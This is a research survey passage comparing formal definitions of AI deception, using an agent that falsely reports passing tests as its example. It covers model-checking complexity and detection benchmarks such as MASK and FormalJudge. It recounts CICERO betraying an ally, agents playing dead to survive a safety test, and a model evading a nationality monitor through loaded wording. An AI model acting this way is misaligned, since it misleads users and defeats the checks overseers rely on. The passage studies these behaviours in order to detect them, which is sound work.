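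This section uses one definition from each family. Van Ditmarsch's classification of announcements represents belief change, and the formulas of Sakama and colleagues represent belief plus intention. Leturc and Bonnet's credible lie represents the logics of agency and ability, because a formula for only the ability to deceive would give the same verdict whatever agent a did. The causal definition is from Ward and colleagues (2023), the effect-based definition is from Park and colleagues, and the internal-state definition is Thormann's definition of strategic deception.

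| Case | Belief change | Belief plus intention | Agency and ability | Causal | Effect-based | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | Lie | Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest error | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fluent guess | Bluff | Bullshit | No | Depends | Yes | No |
| Disbelieved statement | Lie | Lie | No | No | No | No |
| Accidental truth | Lie | Lie | Yes | No | No | No |
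| Misleading truth | No | Half-truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silence | No | Withholding | Depends | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trained reflex | Lie | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Role-play | Lie | No | No | No | No | No |

"Yes" means the case counts as deception. The verdicts concern b's beliefs about the tests or the suite, not about a's honesty. The effect-based definition applies to patterns, so its column covers cases where a behaves the same way in many similar jobs.

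### Whether the speaker must disbelieve the claim

None of the six definitions counts the honest error as deception, but for different reasons. Four exclude it because a believes its report. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes it because a would have reported a failure had it known of one. Park and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on a's beliefs, and excludes the error because scattered accidents don't serve any end other than truth.

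These reasons lead to different verdicts if the errors are all in the same direction. Suppose a model learned in training to read ambiguous output as a pass, because passes earned approval. Each of its reports is sincere, so none is deceptive under five of the definitions, but Park and colleagues would call the pattern deception. They also cite CICERO, which Meta trained to send messages that matched the actions it expected to take. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with England on a demilitarized zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. If CICERO expected to keep the agreement when it made it, it didn't lie. Park and colleagues still count the betrayal as deception, because they think an honest commitment has to be sincere at the start and kept afterwards.

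The definitions classify the fluent guess differently because they differ on whether the speaker must disbelieve what it reports. Agent a believes neither that the tests passed nor that they failed, so van Ditmarsch would call its report a bluff, and Sakama and colleagues would call it bullshit. Leturc and Bonnet's credible lie and Thormann's definition don't apply, because both require agent a to believe that the tests failed. Leturc and Bonnet would say only that agent a has persuaded agent b.

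Under Ward and colleagues' definition, whether a deceived b depends on what a would have written had it known that the tests failed. If a would still have reported a pass, it didn't believe its report, and it deceived b. If a would have reported the failure, it counts as having believed its report, which is odd because it never checked the tests and had no idea whether they passed.

Park and colleagues count the guess as deception if a system produces such reports because they read well or please users. Chen and colleagues also define deception by its effects, but they count indifference to the truth as deception only if the false beliefs reliably benefit the system and the pattern persists across contexts. Otherwise, they treat any benefit as a by-product.

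Theorists also disagree about whether a person must believe a statement is false to lie by making it. Heidenreich reports that Chisholm and Feehan thought a speaker could lie without having any belief about the statement. The logician Liau, whose work Sakama and colleagues review, calls anyone who says something without believing it an "irresponsible liar". For AI agents, it seems better to require only that the agent doesn't believe what it says, because a rule that covered only agents that checked the truth and then lied would reward developers whose agents don't check.

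The verdict on the misleading truth depends on which proposition the speaker has to disbelieve. Van Ditmarsch's classification applies to the sentence a utters, which a believes, so a is truthful. The other definitions apply to b's conclusion that the whole suite passed. Leturc and Bonnet's formula doesn't mention a statement, so it makes this a credible lie even though a said nothing false. Under the causal definition, a knows that the conclusion is false, so it writes what it would write if it knew the conclusion was false. It therefore doesn't believe the conclusion, and it deceives b.

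### Whether the speaker must intend to mislead

The trained reflex is a lie for van Ditmarsch, since a says that the tests passed and believes that they failed. It is deception for Park and colleagues, since training for approval produced a regular pattern of false beliefs. The other four definitions clear it, each because of its own version of intention:

- In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, a does not intend b to believe the report.
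- For Leturc and Bonnet, b's belief is a side effect of what a does, like the death in their insurance fraud.
- For Ward and colleagues, a would have written the same sentence had b's approval been certain, so it wasn't writing to get approval.
- For Thormann, a has no internal state about what b believes.

A reflex can still defeat a safety measure. Park and colleagues describe AI agents that learned to play dead during a test meant to eliminate the fastest-replicating variants, and the agents need not have wanted the testers to believe anything. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intention out of its definition for a more cautious reason, which is that researchers haven't settled whether, or how far, it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

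Role-play is the usual argument for an intention condition. By van Ditmarsch's precondition, a lies to b in a role-play even if b asked for the performance. Heidenreich defends the intention condition because it excludes jokes and play-acting, as when an estate agent names an absurd price for a laugh. Park and colleagues' definition excludes the role-play without requiring intention, because b knows that it is a performance and forms no false belief.

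The two approaches can give different verdicts if b doesn't know that a is playing a role. Suppose a slips into the role of the dishonest contractor without being asked, and b believes what it says. If this happens regularly because a is imitating text, Park and colleagues would call it deception. For Sakama and colleagues, whether it is a lie depends on whether the contractor's intention to fool b is also a's intention, which can't be determined from their formula.

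### Whether anyone has to end up with a false belief

Part of the disagreement about the disbelieved statement is only verbal. Unlike lying, deceiving someone requires success, and Sakama and colleagues call this case attempted deception. But evaluators still have to choose what to look for. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines strategic deception as *attempting* to cause false beliefs systematically to achieve something. That would include a's report even though b didn't believe it, provided a makes such attempts systematically. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* requires only that a misrepresentation can affect what the recipient does. Park and colleagues come closer to this than the table suggests, because they focus on behaviour that *tends* to create false beliefs. For them, one user's disbelief would not rule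 out deception by an agent that most users believe.

In the accidental truth case, b believes the report, but the belief is correct. The causal, effect-based and internal-state definitions require a false belief, so under them a did not deceive b. Leturc and Bonnet's formula requires a to disbelieve the claim but doesn't require the claim to be false, so it still applies. Van Ditmarsch, who would call the report a lie, remarks that someone who later learns their lie was true could say "with some justification" that they weren't really lying. This is no reassurance to an engineer, since the report was correct only because a was wrong about the tests.

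The definitions differ on what counts as causing a belief when a stays silent. User b already believed, wrongly, that the tests had passed, and a did not correct b. Ward and colleagues treat silence as one of a's possible decisions, and a deceives b if it chose silence to get the approval. Thormann's definition explicitly covers stopping someone from learning that a claim is false. Sakama and colleagues call the silence withholding, and count it as deception if it causes b to keep believing that the tests passed. In Leturc and Bonnet's logic, the modeller has to decide whether a deliberately brings about b's belief by keeping quiet.

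On a strict reading of Park and colleagues' definition, *a* didn't produce the belief, because the server did. Other definitions that set intention aside differ on whether withholding a signal counts as a signal. Kenton and colleagues count it in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), but the biologists Searcy and Nowicki do not.

Without an announcement there is normally nothing to classify, but van Ditmarsch suggests that silence can be a lie if everyone knows the rules for speaking. In the muddy children puzzle, children must step forward once they work out that they have mud on their faces, so a child who knows this and stays put has lied. An operator can likewise require a to report every failure. If both a and b know this rule, b will take a's silence to mean that nothing failed. If something did fail, an evaluator can treat the silence like any other false report.

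### What each condition costs

Each condition removes some false alarms, but it also gives the evaluator something else to establish and lets other cases through.

| Condition | False alarm it removes | What the evaluator must observe | What it may let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| a does not believe the claim | Honest error | What a took the result to be when it wrote | Sincere errors that all favour a |
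| a believes the claim is false | Guesses made in good faith | That a had reached a conclusion | Bluffs |
| a intends b to believe it | Trained reflex, role-play | Why a wrote it, or what it would have written otherwise | Harmful reflexes |
| b believes it | Disbelieved statement, role-play | b's beliefs afterwards | Failed attempts |
| The claim is false | Accidental truth | The test results | Lies that happen to be true |
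| a caused b's belief | A belief b got elsewhere | What b would have believed otherwise | Some deceptive silences |

The test results are easy to check, and an evaluator can ask a human user what they believe, but it is harder to find out why they believe it. In the coercion experiments in *Inter-Agent Influence*, one AI agent used threats to get another's approval. Of the 943 approvals that followed a threat, 99.7% came either at the second agent's first reply or after the first agent had also argued its case, and 42% of the coercion transcripts contained a false claim. It is therefore hard to tell whether a threat, an argument or a falsehood produced a given approval. An evaluator would have the same trouble telling whether a lie caused a user's belief if the user had also been given several good reasons for it.

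A stricter definition describes deception more precisely, but a detector built on it may also miss more cases. Suppose an evaluator can recognise disbelief, intention and success 90% of the time each when they are present, and the errors are independent. Requiring all three then catches only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the genuine cases.

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

How strict a definition should be depends on how much harm a false alarm does. An effect-based definition is best for limiting harm because it covers guesses and reflexes as well as lies, and the response to an alarm is usually more testing or retraining, which wrongs no one. Park and colleagues similarly say that debates about definitions will be little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs across society. The definition should also cover silence when the agent has a duty to report.

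A definition used to assign blame should require both disbelief and intention on the speaker's part, because a false accusation is serious. The formulas of Sakama and colleagues fit this use, and they rightly classify a statement as a lie even if the victim doesn't believe it. Compensation requires more than a lie. Heidenreich cites a definition of fraud on which the victim must also act on the lie and lose money or property as a result, and a causal model would help to establish that link. If the person to blame is a developer or an operator, the evaluator has to apply the formulas to that person's beliefs and intentions, not the model's.

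Predicting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share, requires knowing whether the model tracks what people believe and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Thormann's definition comes closest to capturing that ability, and for this purpose it rightly excludes reflexes. But it should cover failed attempts, as Apollo Research's does, because they are as informative about the model as successful ones, and it should also cover bluffs.

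The evaluator also has to know whose goal the deception serves. Apollo Research considers goals supplied in the prompt useful for experiments but not the main concern. It also allows that a model may have no single coherent goal, only preferences that particular contexts activate. In that case, it looks for robust deception that serves one of those preferences. A single lie about a test suite would therefore be weak evidence of scheming, even if it met every condition in the table. The evidence would be much stronger if the same agent lied for the same end in different jobs, to users with different beliefs.

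## Which definitions can be checked by algorithm, and at what cost

If a definition of deception is written as a formula, model checking can help an evaluator apply it. Checking what agents believe now is easy. Checking how a series of messages would change their beliefs can be much harder, and for some questions about what agents could achieve, no algorithm always gives an answer.

### A model check by hand

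In the running example, the actual world is w0, where p ("the tests passed") is false. After the false report, agent a's arrows still run from each world to itself, but both of user b's arrows lead to w1, where p is true.

The formula ¬p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p means that the tests failed, a believes that they failed, and b believes that they passed. A model checker works out where the smallest parts of the formula are true before moving on to the parts that contain them.

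| Part of the formula | At w0 | At w1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | False | True | The model specifies this |
| ¬p | True | False | Opposite of the row above |
| B_a ¬p | True | False | a's only arrow leads back to the same world |
| B_b p | True | True | b's only arrow leads to w1, where p is true |
| ¬p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p | True | False | All three parts are true only at w0 |

The formula is true at the actual world, but this doesn't establish deception, because the formula leaves out cause and intention. It would also be true if a faulty server had shown b an old pass.

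To evaluate a belief, the algorithm visits every world and follows the agent's arrows. In a model with 1,000 worlds, an agent has at most a million arrows, so each belief operator takes at most about a million steps, which a computer can do quickly. If the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, the problem belongs to the class P and is usually practical to solve.

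Checking intention adds little computation. In the formula for lying by Sakama and colleagues, the part about intention is I_a B_b σ. The checker marks the worlds where b believes σ, then tests whether all of a's intention arrows lead to marked worlds. In Leturc and Bonnet's logic, the checker looks up whether a set of worlds is on the list of things that a deliberately brings about. Both checks are fast because the modeller has already done the hard work of supplying the arrows and the list.

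### Checking what messages will do

Formulas such as [lie_a p]B_b p describe the effect of a message that nobody has sent yet. To evaluate this formula, the checker applies the update for the lie and then evaluates B_b p in the updated model.

In 2011, van Ditmarsch described the complexity of checking such formulas as unclear. For credulous hearers, the update rule deletes arrows and never adds worlds, so the model doesn't grow, no matter how many announcements the formula contains. The checker also evaluates each part of the formula in only one version of the model. The problem is therefore in P for these hearers, as it is for truthful public announcements.

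Model checking can take much more computation when some agents don't notice messages. Suppose a can send private notes to a supervising agent, and b doesn't know which ones a has sent. Each note can split every world in two, one where a sent it and one where a didn't, so ten notes can turn one world into 1,024. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) proves that model checking with events of this general kind is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can do it with memory polynomial in the size of the input, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

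Their algorithm saves memory by storing the original model and a list of the events so far instead of building the enlarged model. It goes back through the list to check whether a particular combination of world and events is possible. Van Ditmarsch's method of rewriting formulas about messages as formulas about earlier beliefs would also work, but the rewritten formula can be exponentially longer.

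De Haan and van de Pol (2018) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that model checking is still PSPACE-hard even with just two agents who are never mistaken and events that change no facts. One of their hardness results holds with only two agents and three basic propositions.

Those results are about a fixed series of events. An evaluator may also want to know whether an agent could choose its announcements to bring about a particular belief, whatever others announce in between. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) proves that deciding this is PSPACE-complete for truthful public announcements. Every such announcement that changes the model removes at least one world, so a model with 50 worlds can change at most 49 times. Private messages can add worlds, in which case this limit no longer applies.

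A related algorithm can test a definition before anyone applies it, by determining whether any model satisfies it. This test could have caught the mistake in Icard and Fervari's definition of withholding, whose three conditions can never all hold. Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved that this satisfiability problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so its worst cases are even harder than checking a given model, but that matters less for short definitions, and most are short.

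### Describing worlds instead of listing them

If b's test suite contains 20 tests that can each pass or fail, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible worlds. Symbolic model checkers avoid listing these worlds. In Gattinger (2019), *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL*, a model consists of a set of basic propositions, a formula that is true in all the possible worlds, and a formula for each agent's arrows. In the arrow formulas, a primed letter such as p′ stands for the value of p in the world that an arrow leads to.

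After a's report, a's arrows lead only to worlds with the same test result, so the formula for them is p ↔ p′. All of b's arrows lead to worlds where the tests passed, so the formula for them is p′. The checker can now translate beliefs into ordinary propositional logic:

- B_b p becomes "for both values of p′, if p′ then p′", which is always true.
- B_a ¬p becomes "for both values of p′, if p ↔ p′ then ¬p′", which is true exactly when p is false.

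The formula ¬p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p therefore reduces to ¬p, so whenever the tests fail, a believes that they fail and b believes that they pass. The checker computes this without examining the worlds one at a time.

Gattinger's paper extends the method to events that change facts. Its example is the Sally-Anne task, a psychological test in which Sally puts away a marble and Anne moves it while Sally is out of the room. User b is in Sally's position if b sees the tests pass and a then breaks the program without b noticing. The method stores the old value of p in a new proposition, p°, so the model can represent both what b saw and what is true now.

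The checker SMCDEL uses such models. Its online guide, Gattinger's *SMCDEL*, includes the puzzle of the muddy children, who can see each other's foreheads but not their own. A few lines of input describe all eight worlds for three children. The program then finds two worlds where Alice would know whether she is muddy after hearing that at least one child is. These are the world where only Alice is muddy and the world where nobody is.

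The second world is on the list because a formula about what holds after an announcement is automatically true where nobody could truthfully make that announcement. Similarly, [lie_a p]B_b p is true at every world where a cannot tell that lie, so an evaluator also has to check the precondition B_a ¬p.

SMCDEL's ready-made program handles only knowledge and public announcements. Agents in its models never hold false beliefs, so checking for deception requires using SMCDEL as a Haskell library. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues used another checker, DEMO, to implement an analysis of Liar's Dice, a game in which players lie about hidden dice. Hearers in this analysis never believe what they are told, so it includes lying but not successful deception.

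*Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) shows that symbolic model checking is PSPACE-complete even for formulas that contain no messages. Checking the same formulas is in P when the model lists every world. The difference comes from how theorists measure the input, so it doesn't show that symbolic models are worse. For example, 20 propositions can describe about a million worlds, and a million steps is linear in the length of that list but exponential in the number of propositions.

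In benchmarks, symbolic models have outperformed models that list every world. The proof that symbolic models are hard to check relies on long chains of beliefs about beliefs. Definitions of deception rarely go beyond "b believes that a believes", so typical checks may be easier than the worst case. Behnke and colleagues advise modellers to write the symbolic description directly, because a list of worlds may be too large to write down.

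### Checking what agents could achieve

An algorithm has to search for strategies to check a strategic formula such as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(¬p ∧ B_b p), which means that a can deceive b about the tests. If agents can see the whole state of the system, the algorithm can work backwards. It marks the states where the goal holds, then the states from which a can force the system into a marked state, and so on.

This method can give the wrong answer when a can't see everything. If a can falsify either its summary or the results page, but can't tell which one b reads, the algorithm finds an action that works in each case and wrongly concludes that a has a strategy. A strategy must choose the same action in situations that look the same to a, so the checker has to consider whole strategies. With 3 actions and 20 situations that a can distinguish, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, strategies, even if a bases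 each choice only on what it currently observes.

If a can also use everything it has observed, the number of strategies is unlimited. For models that list every state, the following table gives the computational complexity of checking ATL and ATL*, which allows more complex conditions about time. The results come from *Reasoning about Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, 2025) and *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026).

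| What the agents see and remember | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|
| They see everything | In P | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| They see only part and remember nothing | Δ₂ᴾ: polynomial time with the help of an NP solver | PSPACE-complete |
| They see only part and remember everything | Undecidable | Undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues (2024) note in *Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall* that the problem is decidable if formulas only describe what single agents can do, though the computation required grows at least exponentially. An algorithm can therefore decide in principle whether agent a could deceive agent b by itself, but no general method exists for teams of deceivers who each see different things. A language model with a fixed context length can only remember a limited amount, so undecidability doesn't strictly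 apply to it, but it still has far too many possible histories for a checker to list.

The table also assumes a full list of states, while practical tools such as MCMAS take a short description in terms of variables. He and colleagues prove that checking ATL without memory is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete for such descriptions, correcting an earlier published result. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, which has not been proved for PSPACE-complete problems.

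For formulas about the next step only, it matters whether the agent has to know that its strategy will work. He and colleagues' results imply the following costs:

| Kind of one-step ability | States listed | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: the strategy works from the actual state | In P | PSPACE-complete |
| Subjective: it works from every state the agent considers possible | Between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |

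Checking whether an agent could deceive someone by luck therefore takes less computation than checking whether it could do so knowingly. The first check also matters more for safety.

These results don't cover false beliefs directly, because the models represent only what agents can observe. The modeller has to replace B_b p with an ordinary proposition, such as "b's record shows a pass". *Epistemic JAADL* (Liu, Liang and Liu, 2023) allows agents to be mistaken. In its example, two robots can push a carriage in opposite directions, and each is wrong about where the carriage is. If the agents' strategies don't depend on memory, checking a formula takes at most exponential time. It takes only polynomial space if the formula doesn't involve repeatedly ruling out strategies that the agents believe are inferior.

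### Approximate answers

Some algorithms need less computation because they leave some questions unanswered. In *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information Using Local Models*, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Kim (2025) represent the system only from the point of view of the agent whose ability they want to check. They tested this on a model of an election where a coercer may demand voters' receipts. They checked whether a voter could vote for a particular candidate without handing over the receipt.

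An existing approximation that used the whole system took 2,659 seconds for five voters and exceeded the two-hour limit for six. The new method took less than 0.01 seconds after building the voter's local model, which took about 29 seconds for six voters and over an hour for eight. If voters could vote again, building the model took about 19 seconds for any number of voters from two to nine.

This method is hard to apply to deception. The goal must be something the agent can observe, and a can't observe what b believes. The method can also prove only that an agent has an ability, not that it lacks one, so it can't show that a is unable to deceive b. It could still prove that b has a strategy for never approving a repair without opening the test log, since b can observe both actions.

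For agents with memory, Catta and colleagues check any parts of the model where the agents can see everything. If that doesn't settle the question, they monitor the system while it runs. The monitor reports that a condition holds, fails or is still undetermined, but a favourable report covers only the observed run. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski, 2025) proposes checking parts of the system separately, under assumptions about the rest, including when outcomes are partly random.

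In *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) study hyperproperties, which are conditions that compare several runs of a system. A hyperproperty can express an agent's limited observation by requiring the agent to act the same in any two runs that look the same to it. They prove that strategy logic with imperfect information and a strategy logic for hyperproperties can be translated into each other, with a minor restriction on the formulas. Model checking is undecidable for both.

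This matters for deception because causation, and belief in Ward and colleagues' sense, both depend on comparing the actual run with one where something was different. A logic of hyperproperties is well suited to expressing such conditions, but no algorithm works in every case for the logic in its general form.

### What a causal game requires

Ward and colleagues' definition takes a different kind of input. The evaluator needs a causal graph, a function for each variable, a probability distribution for the hidden randomness and a policy for each agent. The algorithm must then compute three things:

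- what happened in the case in question, and whether φ was false
- what the signaller and the target would each have done had they known whether φ was true
- whether the signaller would have had a reason to change its policy if the target's decision had been guaranteed

This is easy in the war game, because the signaller has only four policies: defending always, never, only when strong or only when weak.

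Larger games take more computation to check. The algorithm can find agent a's best report for each set of test results separately, so it doesn't have to try every policy. If the agent sees the results of 20 tests before reporting a pass or a failure, it has 2^(2^20) policies, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Checking intention also requires finding the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's motive, and ten outcomes have 1,023 non-empty subsets.

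Once the policies are fixed, a causal game is a Bayesian network, and computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general. If the evaluator doesn't know the policies and assumes an equilibrium, they must also find one. Whether the definition is satisfied may depend on which equilibrium they find, as in the war game.

### What each check takes for granted

| Definition | Formal input | Cost | Tools | Inputs assumed and not measured |
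|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief change (van Ditmarsch) | Kripke model and a rule for the hearer | In P for credulous hearers; PSPACE-complete for private events in general | SMCDEL, DEMO | Both agents' beliefs, and how the hearer reacts |
| Belief plus intention (Sakama and colleagues) | Kripke model with extra arrows for intention and communication | Polynomial for lying, if the model lists every world | The method worked by hand above | The speaker's beliefs and intentions |
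| Deliberate action (Leturc and Bonnet) | Kripke model and a list of deliberate results | Polynomial in the size of the model and its lists | The same method, plus a lookup | Beliefs, and what the agent does deliberately |
| Ability to deceive | Graph of states and actions | From P to undecidable | STV, MCMAS-SLK | What agents can do and observe, and what the hearer comes to believe |
| Causal (Ward and colleagues) | Causal graph, utilities and policies | NP-hard for large graphs in general | Software for Bayesian networks | The causal graph, and the agents' utilities |
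| Belief misalignment (Abdulhai and colleagues) | True facts, and the listener's beliefs before and after | A few additions | A short script | None in principle, but a language model estimated the listener's beliefs |

Thormann's definition is not in the table because it doesn't specify a formal model to check. It refers to states inside the system, which someone would have to find first.

Most of these checks take the agents' beliefs as input rather than inferring them. Given a transcript of a false report, the checker will classify the report as a lie, an honest mistake or a bluff depending on which arrows the modeller draws for a. Its result is correct for each of the three models, but the transcript doesn't determine which model describes a.

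A trained neural network doesn't come with these arrows. Wooldridge's definition of knowledge would supply some by treating two situations as indistinguishable if the model receives the same text in both. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and the arrows would define only knowledge, not belief.

Model checking can verify a design or a protocol, but not a trained network's honesty. It takes the system's beliefs as given, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure beliefs in language models.

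### Checking what surrounds the network

Many safety questions don't depend on what the network believes, and some agents store their beliefs explicitly. If a conventional program keeps the last test result in a variable and writes its reports from that variable, engineers can derive its belief arrows from the code and prove that it never reports a pass after recording a failure. Sakama's logic programs also store their beliefs explicitly, but the language models that write most agents' reports don't.

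For those, engineers can check the protocol around the language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to build the formal model. A verification system can construct it from a record of the agent's plans and actions, or engineers can fix it in advance and treat the language model as an oracle that may produce any permitted output. Only the second approach covers every permitted output, because a record is limited to what the agent planned or did on one occasion. If outputs are random, a probabilistic checker can calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

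The propositions in the survey's examples are facts such as whether a user has logged in or whether the agent has exceeded its budget, and none of them describes a belief. The arrows in these models stand for actions that lead from one state to another, not for worlds that an agent considers possible.

In the running example, suppose b looks only at a dashboard, and a may report a pass or a failure whatever the test result, which gives four combinations of result and report. If the dashboard displays a's report, the checker finds the combination where the tests failed and the dashboard shows a pass. If it displays the server's result instead, none of the four combinations leads to a false pass. This guarantee holds whether or not a is honest, so nobody has to determine what a believes. It requires that b trust the dashboard over a's messages and that a be unable to edit the dashboard.

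*FormalJudge* (2026) applies formal checking to agents that make up plausible results instead of reporting failure. A language model translates the requirements into specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier then checks the specifications against a record of the agent's actions. With a judge model of 7 billion parameters, the system detected deceptive behaviour with over 90% accuracy in agents ten times larger than the judge. When agents received the verifier's feedback, their accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds.

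This is an example of checking around a network, but the mathematical guarantee covers only the step from the specification to the verdict. If the language model writes the wrong specification, the verifier will check the wrong thing. The improvement with feedback also shows that agents can learn to satisfy the checks, which is useful if the checks cover everything that matters. It doesn't show that the agents would report honestly on work the checks leave out.

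*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses a lighter method for agents that bargain with each other. Software between the agents tests individual messages against fixed rules during the negotiation, without trying to prove anything about every possible negotiation. The paper reports no known earlier work that used model checking to verify that language models follow negotiation protocols. These rules can catch an offer that violates the protocol but not a bluff about the lowest price a seller would accept, because the protocol doesn't record that price.

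In that case the evaluator needs evidence of what the agent believes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) collects this evidence in an experiment about payments. Before scoring a round for deception, the researchers use a neutral test to confirm that the agent knows how much is owed, and exclude rounds where it fails. They therefore measure the agent's belief instead of assuming it, provided that its answer in the test reflects what it believes when it makes its claim about the payment.

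## Whether a language model's beliefs and intentions can be read from its behaviour

A neutral question can reveal what a model believes only if the model has beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind adopt this view in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They point out that programmers already reason this way. A programmer who notices that Gemini, Google's language model, mistakenly "thinks" a project uses a particular package manager will name the right one in the prompt and try again.

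Other philosophers say that a believer also needs an internal structure that represents what it believes. Smith and colleagues think that such a structure may be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary. If they are right, an evaluator wouldn't need to look inside agent a to find out whether it believes that the tests passed.

### Predicting many answers from one belief

If a model has a belief about a question, that belief should affect everything the model says and does about it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models for this. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case they asked 16 questions, three about how likely something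 was and 13 about a decision that depended on that likelihood.

They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For each yes-or-no decision, they used the formula:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

Here logit(x) means log(x / (1 − x)). The higher z is, the more likely the model is to answer yes, and α and β set the value of z above which yes is more likely than no. If a model's answers changed haphazardly from one prompt to the next, no value of z would fit them all.

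The most capable models fitted well. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. The predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve them. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

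This method can also separate belief from stakes, which Ward and colleagues' definition of belief as acceptance can't always do. An observer who varies the stakes can tell whether someone buys fire insurance because they expect a fire or because a fire would be ruinous. Some of Smolin and Wilder's prompts told models to act if a probability was above one third. Others said that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet on the event that would win 2 points or lose 1. These are all the same decision for an agent that maximizes its expected payoff. The strongest model came close to following the stated thresholds, while weaker ones often needed more confidence to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

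These results are good evidence that capable models have degrees of belief when they answer sincerely. But a test for lying has to establish what a model believes while it says the opposite. In these prompts, the models make single decisions and have no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Even in the Werewolf cases, the model takes the position of an ordinary player, never the werewolf.

The belief may also be specific to one conversation rather than held by the model in general. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the answers. If an evaluator questions a fresh copy of agent a, that copy may therefore have a different belief from the copy that wrote the test report.

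### MASK: the same question with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to catch models contradicting their own beliefs. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%." The test has three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement. The model's answer is its statement, S.
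2. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times, with two indirect questions as well if the answer is yes or no. If the answers are consistent, they give the model's belief, B.
3. Another language model works out what each answer says about the proposition, and a program compares them. If S differs from B, the model lied.

This tests van Ditmarsch's precondition for a lie, that the speaker believes the statement is false (B_a ¬p). Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires an intention to be believed, but they don't check whether the model has this intention. They wrote the examples so that someone could plausibly use the answers to mislead people. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statements were true, its answers agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time.

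Honesty scores on MASK still vary widely between models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of around 45% for most of the models it compares, but 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

The original honesty score is one minus the proportion of lies. A model with no consistent belief about a proposition can't lie about it, so a model that contradicted itself on every neutral question would get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores, and that larger models passed the consistency checks more often. Part of the apparent decline in honesty may arise because larger models have more beliefs to contradict. The score also doesn't penalize bluffs, because a model that invents a statistic without having any view of the true figure has not lied.

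MASK can also miss lies that fall outside the chosen proposition. Smith and colleagues describe a chatbot for a church with a rodent problem. A visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents, and the model says they do, but adds that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company is dealing with them. The model made up both details. MASK counts the answer as honest because the proposition was only that the staff knew of the rodents.

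### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues divide deception into three levels, adapting a scheme for animals:

- Passive deception comes from what something is, not from anything it decides to do. A stick insect looks like a twig and can't stop looking like one.
- Conditioned deception is a response to a situation. A dog may whine at the door as though it needed the toilet, and then play in the garden, because whining has worked before.
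- Tactical deception happens because of its effect on someone's mind. A poker player bluffs because they expect the other player to believe they have a good hand.

An effect-based definition can cover all three levels, but Thormann's definition of strategic deception covers only tactical deception. To tell whether the dog's whining is tactical, one can check whether it continues when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, the dog has probably just learned a habit. Similarly, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, and it probably does this without trying to make them believe anything.

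Other cases are less clear. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been planning to get past the monitor, or acquired a habit of criticizing those applicants. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but the summaries would look the same either way.

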